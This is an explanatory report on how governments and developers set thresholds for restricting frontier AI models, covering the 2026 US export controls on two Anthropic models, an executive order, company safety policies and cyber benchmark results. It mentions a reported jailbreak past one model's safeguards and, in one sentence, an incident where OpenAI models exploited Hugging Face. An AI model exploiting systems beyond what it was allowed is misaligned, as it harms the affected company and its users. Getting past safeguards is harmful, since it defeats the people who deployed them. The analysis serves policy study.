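# Technical thresholds for government intervention in frontier AI models

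## What is a threshold for restricting an AI model?

Frontier models are general-purpose AI models that match or exceed the most capable ones of their time. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google build them and sell access to them. Some of their abilities can be used for harm as well as good. For example, a model that can find a flaw in a program can help an engineer repair it or an intruder exploit it. Governments have begun to restrict particular models for this reason. A threshold is a set level of a measured quantity that triggers a specified consequence.

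In June 2026, before it had published a threshold for restricting AI models, the United States imposed export controls that forced two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, offline for more than two weeks. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), officials gave no specific details of their concern in the letter ordering the restrictions. Developers and customers still cannot tell what finding would lead to another such order.

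### Basic terms and main agencies

A model's weights are the numbers it acquires in training. Anyone with a copy can run the model, alter it and strip out its protections. Many frontier developers keep the weights to themselves and sell access through a website or a programming interface, which lets a customer's software send requests to the model. A company can cut off this access overnight, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded.

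An agent is a model with tools, such as a web browser or a command line, that let it carry out a long, many-step task without a person directing each step. Safeguards are measures, such as trained refusals and usage monitoring, that stop a deployed model from helping with harmful tasks. One common safeguard is a classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks those it labels harmful. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to do what its safeguards should block. Distillation means training one model on another's outputs so that it acquires some of the other's abilities. It doesn't require access to the other model's weights.

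In the US government, the power to restrict a model and the job of testing it belong to different offices. The Commerce Department administers most export controls through its Bureau of Industry and Security. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed Commerce sent the June letter. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also part of Commerce, tests models and their safeguards. The National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon's signals intelligence agency, judges which models pass a classified level of cyber ability. In Britain, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests models for the government, and it helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch.

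### The five parts of a threshold

A drink-driving limit has all five parts of a complete threshold. It has a quantity (alcohol in the blood), a test (a breath or blood sample, on approved equipment), a cut-off (0.08 grams per 100 millilitres in most US states), a decider (first the police officer, then the court) and a consequence (such as a fine or the loss of a licence). Without the cut-off, drivers would know only that they should not drink too much. Experts would argue in every case about how drunk the driver was if there were no agreed test. A driver at 0.09 would not know what would happen next if the decider or the penalty had not been fixed.

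Two existing AI thresholds can be compared with that pattern. The first is Critical, the top level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for severe risks. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches this level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention". It also reaches this level if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

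The other comes from the US government. President Trump's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials sixty days to build a classified test of cyber ability and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".

| Part | Drink-driving limit | OpenAI's Critical cyber level | White House order 14409 |
|---|---|---|---|
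| Quantity | Alcohol in the blood | Ability to attack well-defended systems unaided | "Advanced cyber capabilities" |
| Test | Breath or blood sample | The company's own evaluations and expert judgement | Classified benchmark |
| Cut-off | 0.08 g per 100 ml | A description in words | Secret |
| Who decides | Police, then a court | OpenAI | The NSA director, after consulting other officials |
| What follows | Fine, loss of licence | Stronger safeguards, starting during development | Up to 30 days of early government access, if the developer agrees |

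OpenAI's version is fairly complete, but its cut-off depends on how many systems count as "many" and how well defended a "hardened" one must be. This looseness had practical effects in August 2026, when OpenAI concluded from early tests of a model called Astra that it could not rule out the Critical level. It paused internal work on the model that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. Four weeks later, OpenAI confirmed in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra had reached the level, and released the model with stronger protections. The pause therefore happened because OpenAI could not show that Astra was below the threshold. Anyone who writes a threshold must also decide who bears the burden of proof, because tests are often inconclusive.

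The executive order gives outsiders less information. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order's text does not define a covered frontier model. Ropes & Gray's *Trump’s AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) warns that developers may not know in advance whether a model meets the criteria, because they are classified. Keeping the test questions secret prevents anyone from tuning a model to them, but the government could still publish the pass mark.

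The order also doesn't require a restriction based on the score. Developers take part voluntarily, and the order expressly rules out using that section to create a mandatory licensing or preclearance requirement. A model can therefore cross the NSA's threshold and still be sold. The June restriction applied to two models even though no threshold had been published for them. "Trigger" is a useful word for cases like this, meaning the finding or event that leads a government to act, whether or not anyone had stated a threshold beforehand.

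The comparison with drink-driving also makes AI testing look more reliable than it is. Two competent laboratories will get much the same reading from one blood sample, but a model's score depends heavily on elicitation, meaning the effort, tools and computing budget that testers use to bring out its full ability. In an October 2024 entry in the public history of its safety policy, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model make several attempts and keeping the best.

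Governments usually worry about marginal capability, meaning what a model lets a user do beyond what other available tools and models already allow. Measuring this requires a baseline, and the result depends on the baseline's date. OpenAI's threshold for biological and chemical weapons uses the tools of 2021 as a fixed baseline, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks uses the tools that exist on the day of the assessment. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbroken model that found the flaw then would have received a severity rating, but one that does the same today rates zero because every scanner now detects the flaw.

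If the baseline is fixed, nearly every new model will eventually exceed the threshold, which will then no longer distinguish between models. A moving baseline avoids this problem, but the whole industry can then advance in small steps, each barely ahead of the last, without any release counting as a large gain.

### Five kinds of trigger

A government might restrict a model on at least five kinds of evidence:

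- **What the model can do.** Testers set it cyber tasks and record which ones it completes.
- **How well its safeguards hold.** Testers try to jailbreak it and judge how much each success unlocks.
- **Who can reach it.** Officials look at the users, and in the June case at their nationality.
- **What it has done.** Investigators reconstruct a case of agentic hacking, an intrusion in which an AI agent carried out many of the steps itself.
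- **Whether others can copy it.** Analysts look for signs that a rival has distilled the model from its outputs.

No single score can represent all of these. For example, the two models in the June order, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, share one underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with heavy safeguards and gave Mythos 5, which has fewer, to a small number of trusted partners for defensive security work. A test of the underlying model's raw ability would give both products the same score, but most of the difference in their risk comes from their safeguards and who can use each product, which such a test doesn't measure.

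A new model can also be both more capable and better protected than the last. Astra was the first model that OpenAI placed at the Critical level, and OpenAI also reported that it was significantly harder to jailbreak than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. An index that combined the two measurements could rank Astra as safer or more dangerous than Sol, depending on their weights, so a regulator would learn more from seeing the two figures separately.

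A model's tested ability also doesn't always predict its conduct. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI models exploited Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI, the incident did not involve Astra, its first model at the Critical level, so a trigger set at that level would have missed it. OpenAI still paused one kind of training for two weeks, which its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes to the incident and the Astra findings together.

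The last two kinds of evidence concern the user's nationality and distillation into a second model, rather than the model's own behaviour. The June directive extended to Anthropic's foreign employees, so two engineers at the company could have had different rights to the same system. Assessing distillation requires measuring how much ability the second model gained, but the company or government doing so may have no access to that model's training records.

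Of the kinds of trigger on this list, Executive Order 14409 has a threshold only for cyber ability, which is all that its classified benchmark covers. Its statement of policy includes protecting American intellectual property from theft by adversaries, which could include distillation, and one section makes it a priority to prosecute people who use AI agents to break into computers, but neither sets a threshold.

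### Origins in company safety policies

AI developers were the first to tie consequences to levels of capability in practice. METR proposed the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first such policy that September. The policy made if-then commitments. If a model passed a certain level, such as having enough biological skill to help someone make a dangerous weapon, Anthropic would bring in stricter safeguards against misuse and theft of the weights. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish such policies, and four more joined later. By December 2025, METR counted twelve published policies, nine of which contained capability thresholds, most commonly for biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research.

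The companies wrote these levels, ran most of the tests and chose the safeguards. Microsoft defended setting thresholds in words rather than numbers, arguing that the understanding of frontier risks was still at an early stage and needed flexibility. Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025), in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, objected to the whole arrangement. They pointed out that Google alone had decided where its threshold lay, whether its Gemini model had crossed it and what to do next, whereas food and drug manufacturers are not the sole judges of their own products' safety. This is a strong objection about who should decide, but it does less to solve the measurement problem, which an independent body would also face.

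When Anthropic (2026) rewrote its policy in February, it said that pre-set capability levels had turned out "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but those tests were too weak to show that it was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available before the trials ended. Anthropic had hoped that a crossed threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but it conceded that its uncertainty made the case for action weak.

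The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* therefore calls for developers to make a strong argument that a model is safe. The company says it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a risk threshold. The policy still includes some numerical criteria. For example, the threshold for automated research counts as met if the pace of AI progress doubles and automation is a plausible cause of much of the increase. Assessing the cause still requires judgement.

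Other developers have revised their policies too. Google DeepMind (2025) tightened the definitions of its critical levels in September 2025, then added a lower tier in April 2026. According to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, reaching the lower tier triggers assessment and mitigation before the risk becomes critical. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it needed an approach beyond its current framework.

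GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes the company policies as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish how they define and assess their thresholds for catastrophic risk. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice must define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that their model has not reached. Under both, developers still choose where to set the levels.

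## What led the US government to restrict models in 2026?

The US government began to make some of these decisions itself in June 2026. The change started in April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with powerful hacking abilities, and shared it with selected partners instead of the public. By early May, White House officials had briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on early plans for a response, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). Some officials wanted the government to get new models first but not to have the power to block their release. That same week, the Commerce Department announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

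### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the order on June 2. Section 3, on frontier models, required the Treasury, the Pentagon (through the NSA) and Homeland Security (through its cybersecurity agency) to produce a test and a procedure within sixty days.

The test for a covered frontier model is a classified cyber benchmark. The White House order directs officials to "determine the threshold" for such models, then assigns "such a determination" to the NSA director. This could mean that the director sets the threshold, applies it to each model, or both. Officials share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a company is not guaranteed to see even its own model's result.

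The procedure is voluntary. A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development counts as covered. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". That release may come before the public release, although press reports often describe the period as 30 days before public release. The order sets no minimum period and doesn't say what officials should do if they find something alarming. Developers and the government choose the trusted partners together, and these partners get early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

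The clause ruling out mandatory licensing covers only Section 3 and does not limit the government's other powers. Just Security argued that the order could not lawfully have created a licensing requirement anyway, because it invoked no statute that would support one. But ten days after the signing, Commerce used one of the government's other powers, export control.

### The restriction of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

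Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday, June 9. On Thursday Andy Jassy, the chief executive of Amazon, told the White House that users could get around Fable 5's safeguards. *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) reconstructs what happened from the accounts of anonymous officials. Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, was responding to the administration's request for feedback. By Friday morning Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles were meeting about the model. Officials spent about 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily, including in several tense calls with its chief executive, Dario Amodei.

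The Commerce letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 that afternoon. The company had ninety minutes to comply, according to the *Complaint* (2026) that the non-profit Protect Democracy filed in a lawsuit for government records. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic now needed a licence to give any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model, and threatened civil and criminal penalties. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for all users.

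News agencies that saw the letter described its reasoning differently. Bloomberg reported in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) that Lutnick gave no basis for why the restrictions were necessary. Reuters reported in Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) that he cited a fear that military intelligence in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models. Both descriptions can be accurate if Lutnick named a danger without giving evidence for it, which would also fit Anthropic's complaint that the letter lacked specific details.

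Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials on June 15, and daily talks followed. On June 26 Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore access to Mythos 5 for its own foreign staff and for organisations listed in an annex to a second letter, including their foreign employees. Fatimah (2026) reported in *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* that this covered more than 100 companies and institutions. The letter didn't mention Fable 5, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. Lutnick withdrew all the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

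Mythos 5, the model with fewer safeguards, came back first, to users the government had approved. Its partners didn't need a jailbreak to use its cyber abilities, so a finding about Fable 5's safeguards can't fully explain why the June 12 letter covered both models. The sequence makes more sense if officials cared a great deal about who had access.

### Two accounts of the decision

Officials mainly complained about Anthropic's reaction to what they considered a credible warning. According to ANI's *US Export Controls on Anthropic AI* (2026), David Sacks, co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, said that Anthropic had refused to fix a jailbreak and that the controls were meant to make it do so. Kirsten Davies, a Pentagon official, backed the action. Another senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in handling the concerns, according to Lawrence's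 *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026). Anthropic had assured the government that Fable 5 was safe, but one of its investors was now telling officials otherwise.

Anthropic said on June 12 that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. The company had reviewed a report that it believed lay behind the order, and said other public models could do the same things. It said such a finding did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people. It argued that applying that standard to everyone would halt nearly all new releases by frontier developers. But it said officials should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent process set out in law.

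Both sides agree that someone found a way past the safeguards, that officials asked Anthropic to withdraw the model, and that Anthropic declined. They disagree about how serious the jailbreak was, which determines whether Anthropic's refusal was reckless or reasonable. There was no agreed scale of severity to settle the matter.

Later events gave some support to each side. Within three weeks Anthropic had trained a classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, so what officials had asked for was possible, though the classifier also flagged more harmless coding requests. But Anthropic also reported that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that is a fair account of CAISI's view, it is hard to see why the old safeguards justified an emergency order.

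Officials also gave reasons that had little to do with a repair. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that one official told Axios the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems, which could take a few weeks. A new classifier would address Sacks's complaint but would not meet this condition. Fear of foreign military intelligence would call for better user screening, and lost trust might require Anthropic to change how it dealt with officials. Anthropic could not tell from these statements which problem it had to solve to make its models available again.

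Some observers suspect that the administration's existing feud with Anthropic contributed. Since February the Pentagon had been fighting the company in court over an attempt to label it a "supply chain risk", following a dispute about its contract for AI services on classified systems. Transformer found it hard to tell whether the June order reflected concern about safety or a wish to crush a company the administration disliked. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* also cites the feud as a reason for distrust, but concedes that another administration might have taken similar action against Mythos. The evidence for a political motive is circumstantial. Amazon's warning gave officials a separate reason to act, and within two weeks they had also asked Anthropic's largest rival to hold back a model.

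### The limited release of GPT-5.6

The White House's cybersecurity and science policy offices asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month. It had thought it might need to stagger the launch but did not expect the government to approve each customer, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). On June 26, about 20 approved companies got access.

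OpenAI presented its cooperation as voluntary but wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from cyber defenders and other users. OpenAI accepted the limits as the quickest route to a general release. The administration cleared GPT-5.6 on July 8, and OpenAI launched it publicly the next day.

OpenAI rated Sol, the most capable version, below its Critical level for cybersecurity. In tests on the web browsers Chromium and Firefox, Sol found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack, but it didn't produce a complete working exploit on its own. OpenAI added that benchmark thresholds cannot capture every way people might use a model or combine it with other tools. The government therefore intervened at a lower level of ability than the company's top threshold. Officials cited security concerns but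 published no test result that would explain the limit in June or the clearance in July.

### What developers knew beforehand

Developers could have predicted very little of this from the public rules in early June. The table compares both restrictions with the five parts of a threshold.

| Part | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 | Known beforehand? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Weakness of safeguards, according to officials; risk of foreign military use, according to the letter | Security concerns, not specified | No |
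| Test | A report by Amazon's researchers | About a month of previews for officials; any tests unpublished | No |
| Cut-off | None published | None published | No |
| Who decides | The commerce secretary, after White House meetings | Two White House offices | In part |
| What follows | A licence requirement for all foreign nationals, and in practice a shutdown | A launch limited to about 20 approved companies | No |

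The Commerce Department's role was the most predictable part, since it already ran export controls. But according to Protect Democracy's complaint, the department had never used this authority to control access to an AI model. Executive Order 14409 instead referred developers to the NSA director, and under the order the only consequence of a high cyber score was an invitation to share the model early. The classified benchmark was not due until August.

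Transformer called the June 12 decision "entirely arbitrary" because it was not based on a formal testing process or an agreed threshold. That is a fair criticism of the procedure, but the danger may still have been real. Officials had learned of a possible weakness in a model that was already on sale, and they had no published rule for assessing it. Waiting for the benchmark would have taken about seven weeks, and it would have tested cyber ability rather than the strength of Fable 5's safeguards.

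### The conditions for lifting the controls

The terms on which Anthropic got its models back come closest to a public statement of what the government wanted. In the June 26 letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Commerce said it had evaluated "diversion risks", which in export control are the risks of a product reaching a forbidden user or use. It added that Lutnick had decided suitable safeguards were in place and that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on protocols, standards and releases, but it did not elaborate.

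The June 30 letter contained three conditions, according to the Reuters account carried by DW. Anthropic agreed to:

- detect and address security risks proactively;
- cooperate with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models;
- report any malicious activity to the government.

Lutnick added that Commerce could bring the restrictions back if the company broke these commitments or if circumstances changed.

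Anthropic published its own, longer list the same day. For models that "materially advance the capability frontier" in areas relevant to national security, it promised officials early access to the models and their safeguards, and help from its engineers in testing them. It would investigate significant jailbreaks quickly, notify the government, and hand over new safeguards for independent testing. It would send officials its threat reports before publishing them. It also promised dedicated research teams, computing power for government tests, and work on a voluntary industry standard.

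Officials can easily check some of these promises, such as whether they received early access to a model or a report of misuse. But a rival developer could not use the list to tell whether its own model was safe from an order. Neither the company nor the government published a deadline for reporting a jailbreak or a level of severity that would lead to withdrawal. The 99% figure describes how well one classifier handled one technique, and Commerce never announced it as a pass mark. Anthropic's promise of early access also depends on a judgement about what counts as a material advance.

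The conditions are therefore better described as duties for one company than as a standard. They are even less useful as a guide because the government can restore the controls if "circumstances change", so Anthropic could keep every promise and still lose permission to sell the models abroad. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* reported that Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration at Commerce under George W. Bush, welcomed the lifting of the controls but criticised "ad hoc, transactional policymaking". He thought the Biden administration's proposed AI rules were flawed and overly complex, but at least predictable.

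### The unpublished framework

The framework required by the executive order could have replaced these one-off arrangements with a common procedure. The White House said on August 3 that it had met the deadline, but it would not disclose the framework's contents. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Asked about the secrecy, an official said that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The next day, officials went through the document with invited companies, including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026).

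Most of what outsiders know about the framework's contents comes from people briefed on those meetings. They told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the framework covers closed models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either phrase. It excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download, and states that it doesn't restrict them after release. During the government's review, the models would be kept in high-security environments with limited staff access and detailed logs of who used them. Several parts of the administration would take part, and officials encouraged companies to submit versions close to the ones they planned to release.

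The request for near-final versions makes sense for testing, because late changes to a model or its safeguards can make earlier results out of date. But it leaves the developer less time to fix problems before launch. The order sets a 30-day maximum, but the public does not know how long reviews last in practice.

The test measures and cut-off are classified. Officials have not disclosed which models count as covered, who has joined, or whether foreign governments can become trusted partners. In October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covered and who had access to it. According to Semafor, companies left out of the August briefing may decide not to take part because they know too little about the framework.

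Defenders of the secrecy have cited national security and pointed out that the document is still evolving. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, accepted that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark, but told The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026), "There is no good reason to hide how the program works." Protect Democracy made the same distinction when it sued four agencies on September 1. It asked for the procedure, the participants and the legal authority, but not the classified benchmark or threshold.

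In September, the government produced 132 pages that revealed the framework only "very partly", according to Marcus (2026) in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. On October 30 it refused to release anything more specific. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the index of the withheld records, which total 60 pages. One is a seven-page document titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated July 31. Another is a draft executive order from May, which the government identified as its record on legal authority. The rest are emails to AI companies and one Commerce letter, which name trusted partners cleared for early access to a covered model.

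Among other grounds, officials withheld the framework under the exemption for classified national security information, saying its release could cause "grave damage". This seems inconsistent with the August remark, which treated the document as unclassified. They withheld the partners' names partly because the names came from confidential customer lists. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* noted in early November that officials had refused despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy. No published copy of the framework had been found by early December 2026.

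### Is this a licensing system?

Critics with quite different politics have called the result de facto licensing, meaning that developers need permission in practice even though no law requires it. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) made this argument on the day of the GPT-5.6 preview. Its author had predicted, when Trump signed the order, that the voluntary programme would become compulsory, and considered the prediction confirmed. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute told Semafor that the administration was moving toward a more arbitrary and burdensome approach than its predecessor's.

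The Center for American Progress makes the fullest case that the government's steps together amounted to licensing. It accepts that no single step created a licence, but argues that once Commerce had forced one company's products offline, every other developer had reason to treat a request as an order. Two weeks later, OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6 and waited for clearance before its public launch. Lutnick also said that the government and Anthropic had worked "to analyze and approve Fable 5", which sounds like the language of a licensing office.

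However, the executive order disclaims any licensing requirement, and OpenAI described its own cooperation as voluntary. The framework reportedly leaves out open models and many companies with less advanced systems. A normal licensing system would have an application, published criteria and a reasoned decision that the applicant could challenge. Developers had none of these in June, so calling the arrangement "licensing" may make it sound more orderly than it was.

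The label fits the events of June and July well, since officials stopped one company's sales and approved another's customers one at a time. Later events are harder to judge. The withheld emails run from June 25 to September 17, so officials were still corresponding about trusted partners well after GPT-5.6 had gone on general sale. But the index's descriptions of the emails don't show whether the government delayed any later model or only helped choose who saw it first.

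## Can a cyber benchmark show that a model is too dangerous to release?

The NSA's benchmark is classified, but developers, UK AISI and CAISI publish results from many other cyber tests. These results leave little doubt that the best models of 2026 can carry out serious attacks under test conditions. The harm a release would cause is much harder to estimate from a score, and a low score is weak evidence that a model is safe.

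### What the tests measure

The simplest tests are capture-the-flag puzzles. Testers plant a weakness in a small system, and the model has to exploit it to recover a hidden piece of text, the "flag". The score is the share of puzzles solved. CyBench, a public set of 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, is one of the best known. Anthropic ran 35 of them on Claude Mythos Preview, which it announced in April 2026, and the model solved every puzzle on each of ten attempts. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, had already done the same across thirty attempts.

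UK AISI grades its own puzzles on four levels, and the highest, expert, normally requires at least ten years' experience. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that no model could complete an expert-level puzzle before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview completed them 73% of the time, averaged over five runs of up to 50 million tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes).

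Other tests use real software. SEC-Bench Pro contains 183 known flaws in the parts of web browsers that run JavaScript, the code inside web pages. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model has to find a flaw and produce an input that triggers it. A grader then runs that input on vulnerable and repaired versions of the software to check that it triggered the right flaw. FrontierCyber, built by the security company Irregular, is more open-ended. Its 226 challenges use current commercial software and hardware, with no planted flaws or prepared solutions.

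Finding a software flaw and exploiting it are different skills. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 was better than earlier Opus models at finding flaws but well behind Mythos 5 at exploiting them. ExploitBench and ExploitGym test exploitation. ExploitBench gives the model 41 known flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, along with the fix for each, and the model has to build a working attack. Graders check for 16 milestones, from reaching the faulty code to running any code the attacker chooses. A model that reaches the last milestone in any of five attempts earns full credit for that flaw. Otherwise it earns the fraction of milestones it reached. ExploitGym has 869 challenges and gives no partial credit.

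The table compares GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, with its predecessor. It also includes SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can figure out how a program works without seeing its source code, and CyScenarioBench, a set of ten long attack scenarios. The figures come from OpenAI, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, and noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a review that collects several of OpenAI's scores.

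| Test | Tasks | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC-Bench Pro | 183 | 79.1% | 85.4% |
| FrontierCyber | 226 | 15% | 38% |
| ExploitBench | 41 | 78.5% | 100% |
| ExploitBench, flaws from June to August 2026 | 20 | 11.5% | 39.0% |
| ExploitGym | 869 | 30.3% | 42.4% |
| SRE-Bench, one attempt | 262 | 55.9% | 88.0% |
| SRE-Bench, best of four attempts | 262 | 68.7% | 99.2% |
| CyScenarioBench, average success | 10 | 27% | 59% |

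Astra beat Sol on every test, by 6 to 32 percentage points. A rule restricting any model that scored at least 20 points higher than its predecessor would apply to Astra on some of these tests but not on others.

A cyber range comes closest to a real attack. UK AISI's range The Last Ones simulates a company network of about 20 machines, with a 32-step path from first access to full takeover that UK AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts with up to 100 million tokens each. GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model released soon afterwards, also finished in 3 of 10, according to UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. A newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 and completed a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment.

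In July, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that four publicly released closed models had finished The Last Ones. Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose weights the developer planned to publish that month for anyone to download, finished in 1 of 10 attempts. A threshold set at completing the range would have covered only one model in early April but at least five by late July.

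Average steps reached on the range are a rough measure of progress because some steps take much more work than others. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best US models reached 28.5. But in an earlier UK AISI paper, a run that completed 22 of the 32 steps covered only about 6 of an estimated 14 hours of expert work. The estimate for the whole range has since risen to 20 hours, so the amount of expert work is also uncertain.

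### How companies word their thresholds

Developers have described their own cyber thresholds in words, not as scores on tests like these. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body for frontier developers, lists the thresholds of six member companies as of January 2026, and all six are written this way. For Microsoft and OpenAI, it lists the second-highest level, which both policies call High.

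| Company | Attacker the model helps | What the model must make possible |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Moderately skilled | Finding new, valuable flaws and automating their exploitation |
| Anthropic | Not specified | Significantly enhancing or automating sophisticated, destructive attacks |
| Google DeepMind | Not specified | Enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale" |
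| Meta | Not specified | Automated takeover of a well-protected company network; automated attacks through critical new flaws in popular software; or fraud causing widespread economic damage |
| Microsoft | Low to medium skill | Highly disruptive or destructive attacks, including on critical infrastructure |
| OpenAI | Not specified | Automated attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets, or automated discovery and exploitation of useful flaws |

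These policies could lead to different decisions about a model that reliably completes The Last Ones. Meta's level for company networks would not apply, because it describes a fully patched network with multi-factor authentication and this range is deliberately vulnerable. Amazon's threshold depends on discovering new flaws, which is a different skill from following an attack path through a network. Google DeepMind's depends on expected harm, which the number of completed steps does not measure. Under Anthropic's wording, someone would have to decide whether the model had "significantly" enhanced a sophisticated attack.

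The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that words such as "significant" and "material" leave room for judgement, and that the industry has little agreement on what counts as best-practice security. It also notes that most thresholds mainly concern help for unskilled attackers, not for expert, well-funded groups, who might do the most damage. Microsoft's top level is an exception because it includes help for "a well-resourced and expert actor". Some policies have changed since January, but OpenAI used the same definition of Critical when it assessed Astra in September.

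Astra shows how much depends on judgement even after extensive testing. OpenAI's experts gave it a widely used browser and an operating system and told it to break into them. They supervised the model but were not allowed to give it ideas. Astra had web access and up to 64 subordinate agents, and it built a working browser attack in 29 hours. The experts then found that this version of the browser lacked some of its normal protections, so they asked Astra to attack the official release, which took another 12 hours. In the operating system test, Astra started from an ordinary user account and gained full control within 12 hours. OpenAI cited these attacks alongside the benchmark results in *Path to Astra* (2026) when it concluded that the model had reached the Critical level.

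Irregular also tested Astra and saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Astra solved none of FrontierCyber's seven hardest challenges. It broke into a common browser's JavaScript engine, but the testers had switched off the sandbox that normally contains such a break-in. These findings don't contradict OpenAI's, because the targets were different and Irregular's tests ran without internet access. But OpenAI's definition refers to "many" hardened systems, and Astra succeeded against two in the expert tests OpenAI has published. Astra could plausibly do the same to many others, but that is an inference from two cases.

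### When a score is close to the cut-off

Suppose a regulator replaced this wording with a number and restricted any model that could solve at least 50% of a certain kind of task. Testers write 40 tasks, and a model solves 22. Its score of 55% is above the threshold.

But the 40 tasks are only a sample of those testers could have written, and the model might have done worse on another 40. Statisticians express this uncertainty as a 95% interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true value about 95 times in 100. For 22 out of 40, one standard method (Wilson's) gives an interval from about 40% to 69%, so the model's true success rate could easily be below the cut-off.

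Any score from 14 to 26 on this test leaves 50% inside the interval. A regulator who must prove that a model is over the line therefore needs a score of at least 27, while a developer who must prove that its model is under the line needs a score of 13 or less. The burden of proof matters more here than the official cut-off of 20. Testers would need about 400 tasks for a score of 55% to be clearly above 50%.

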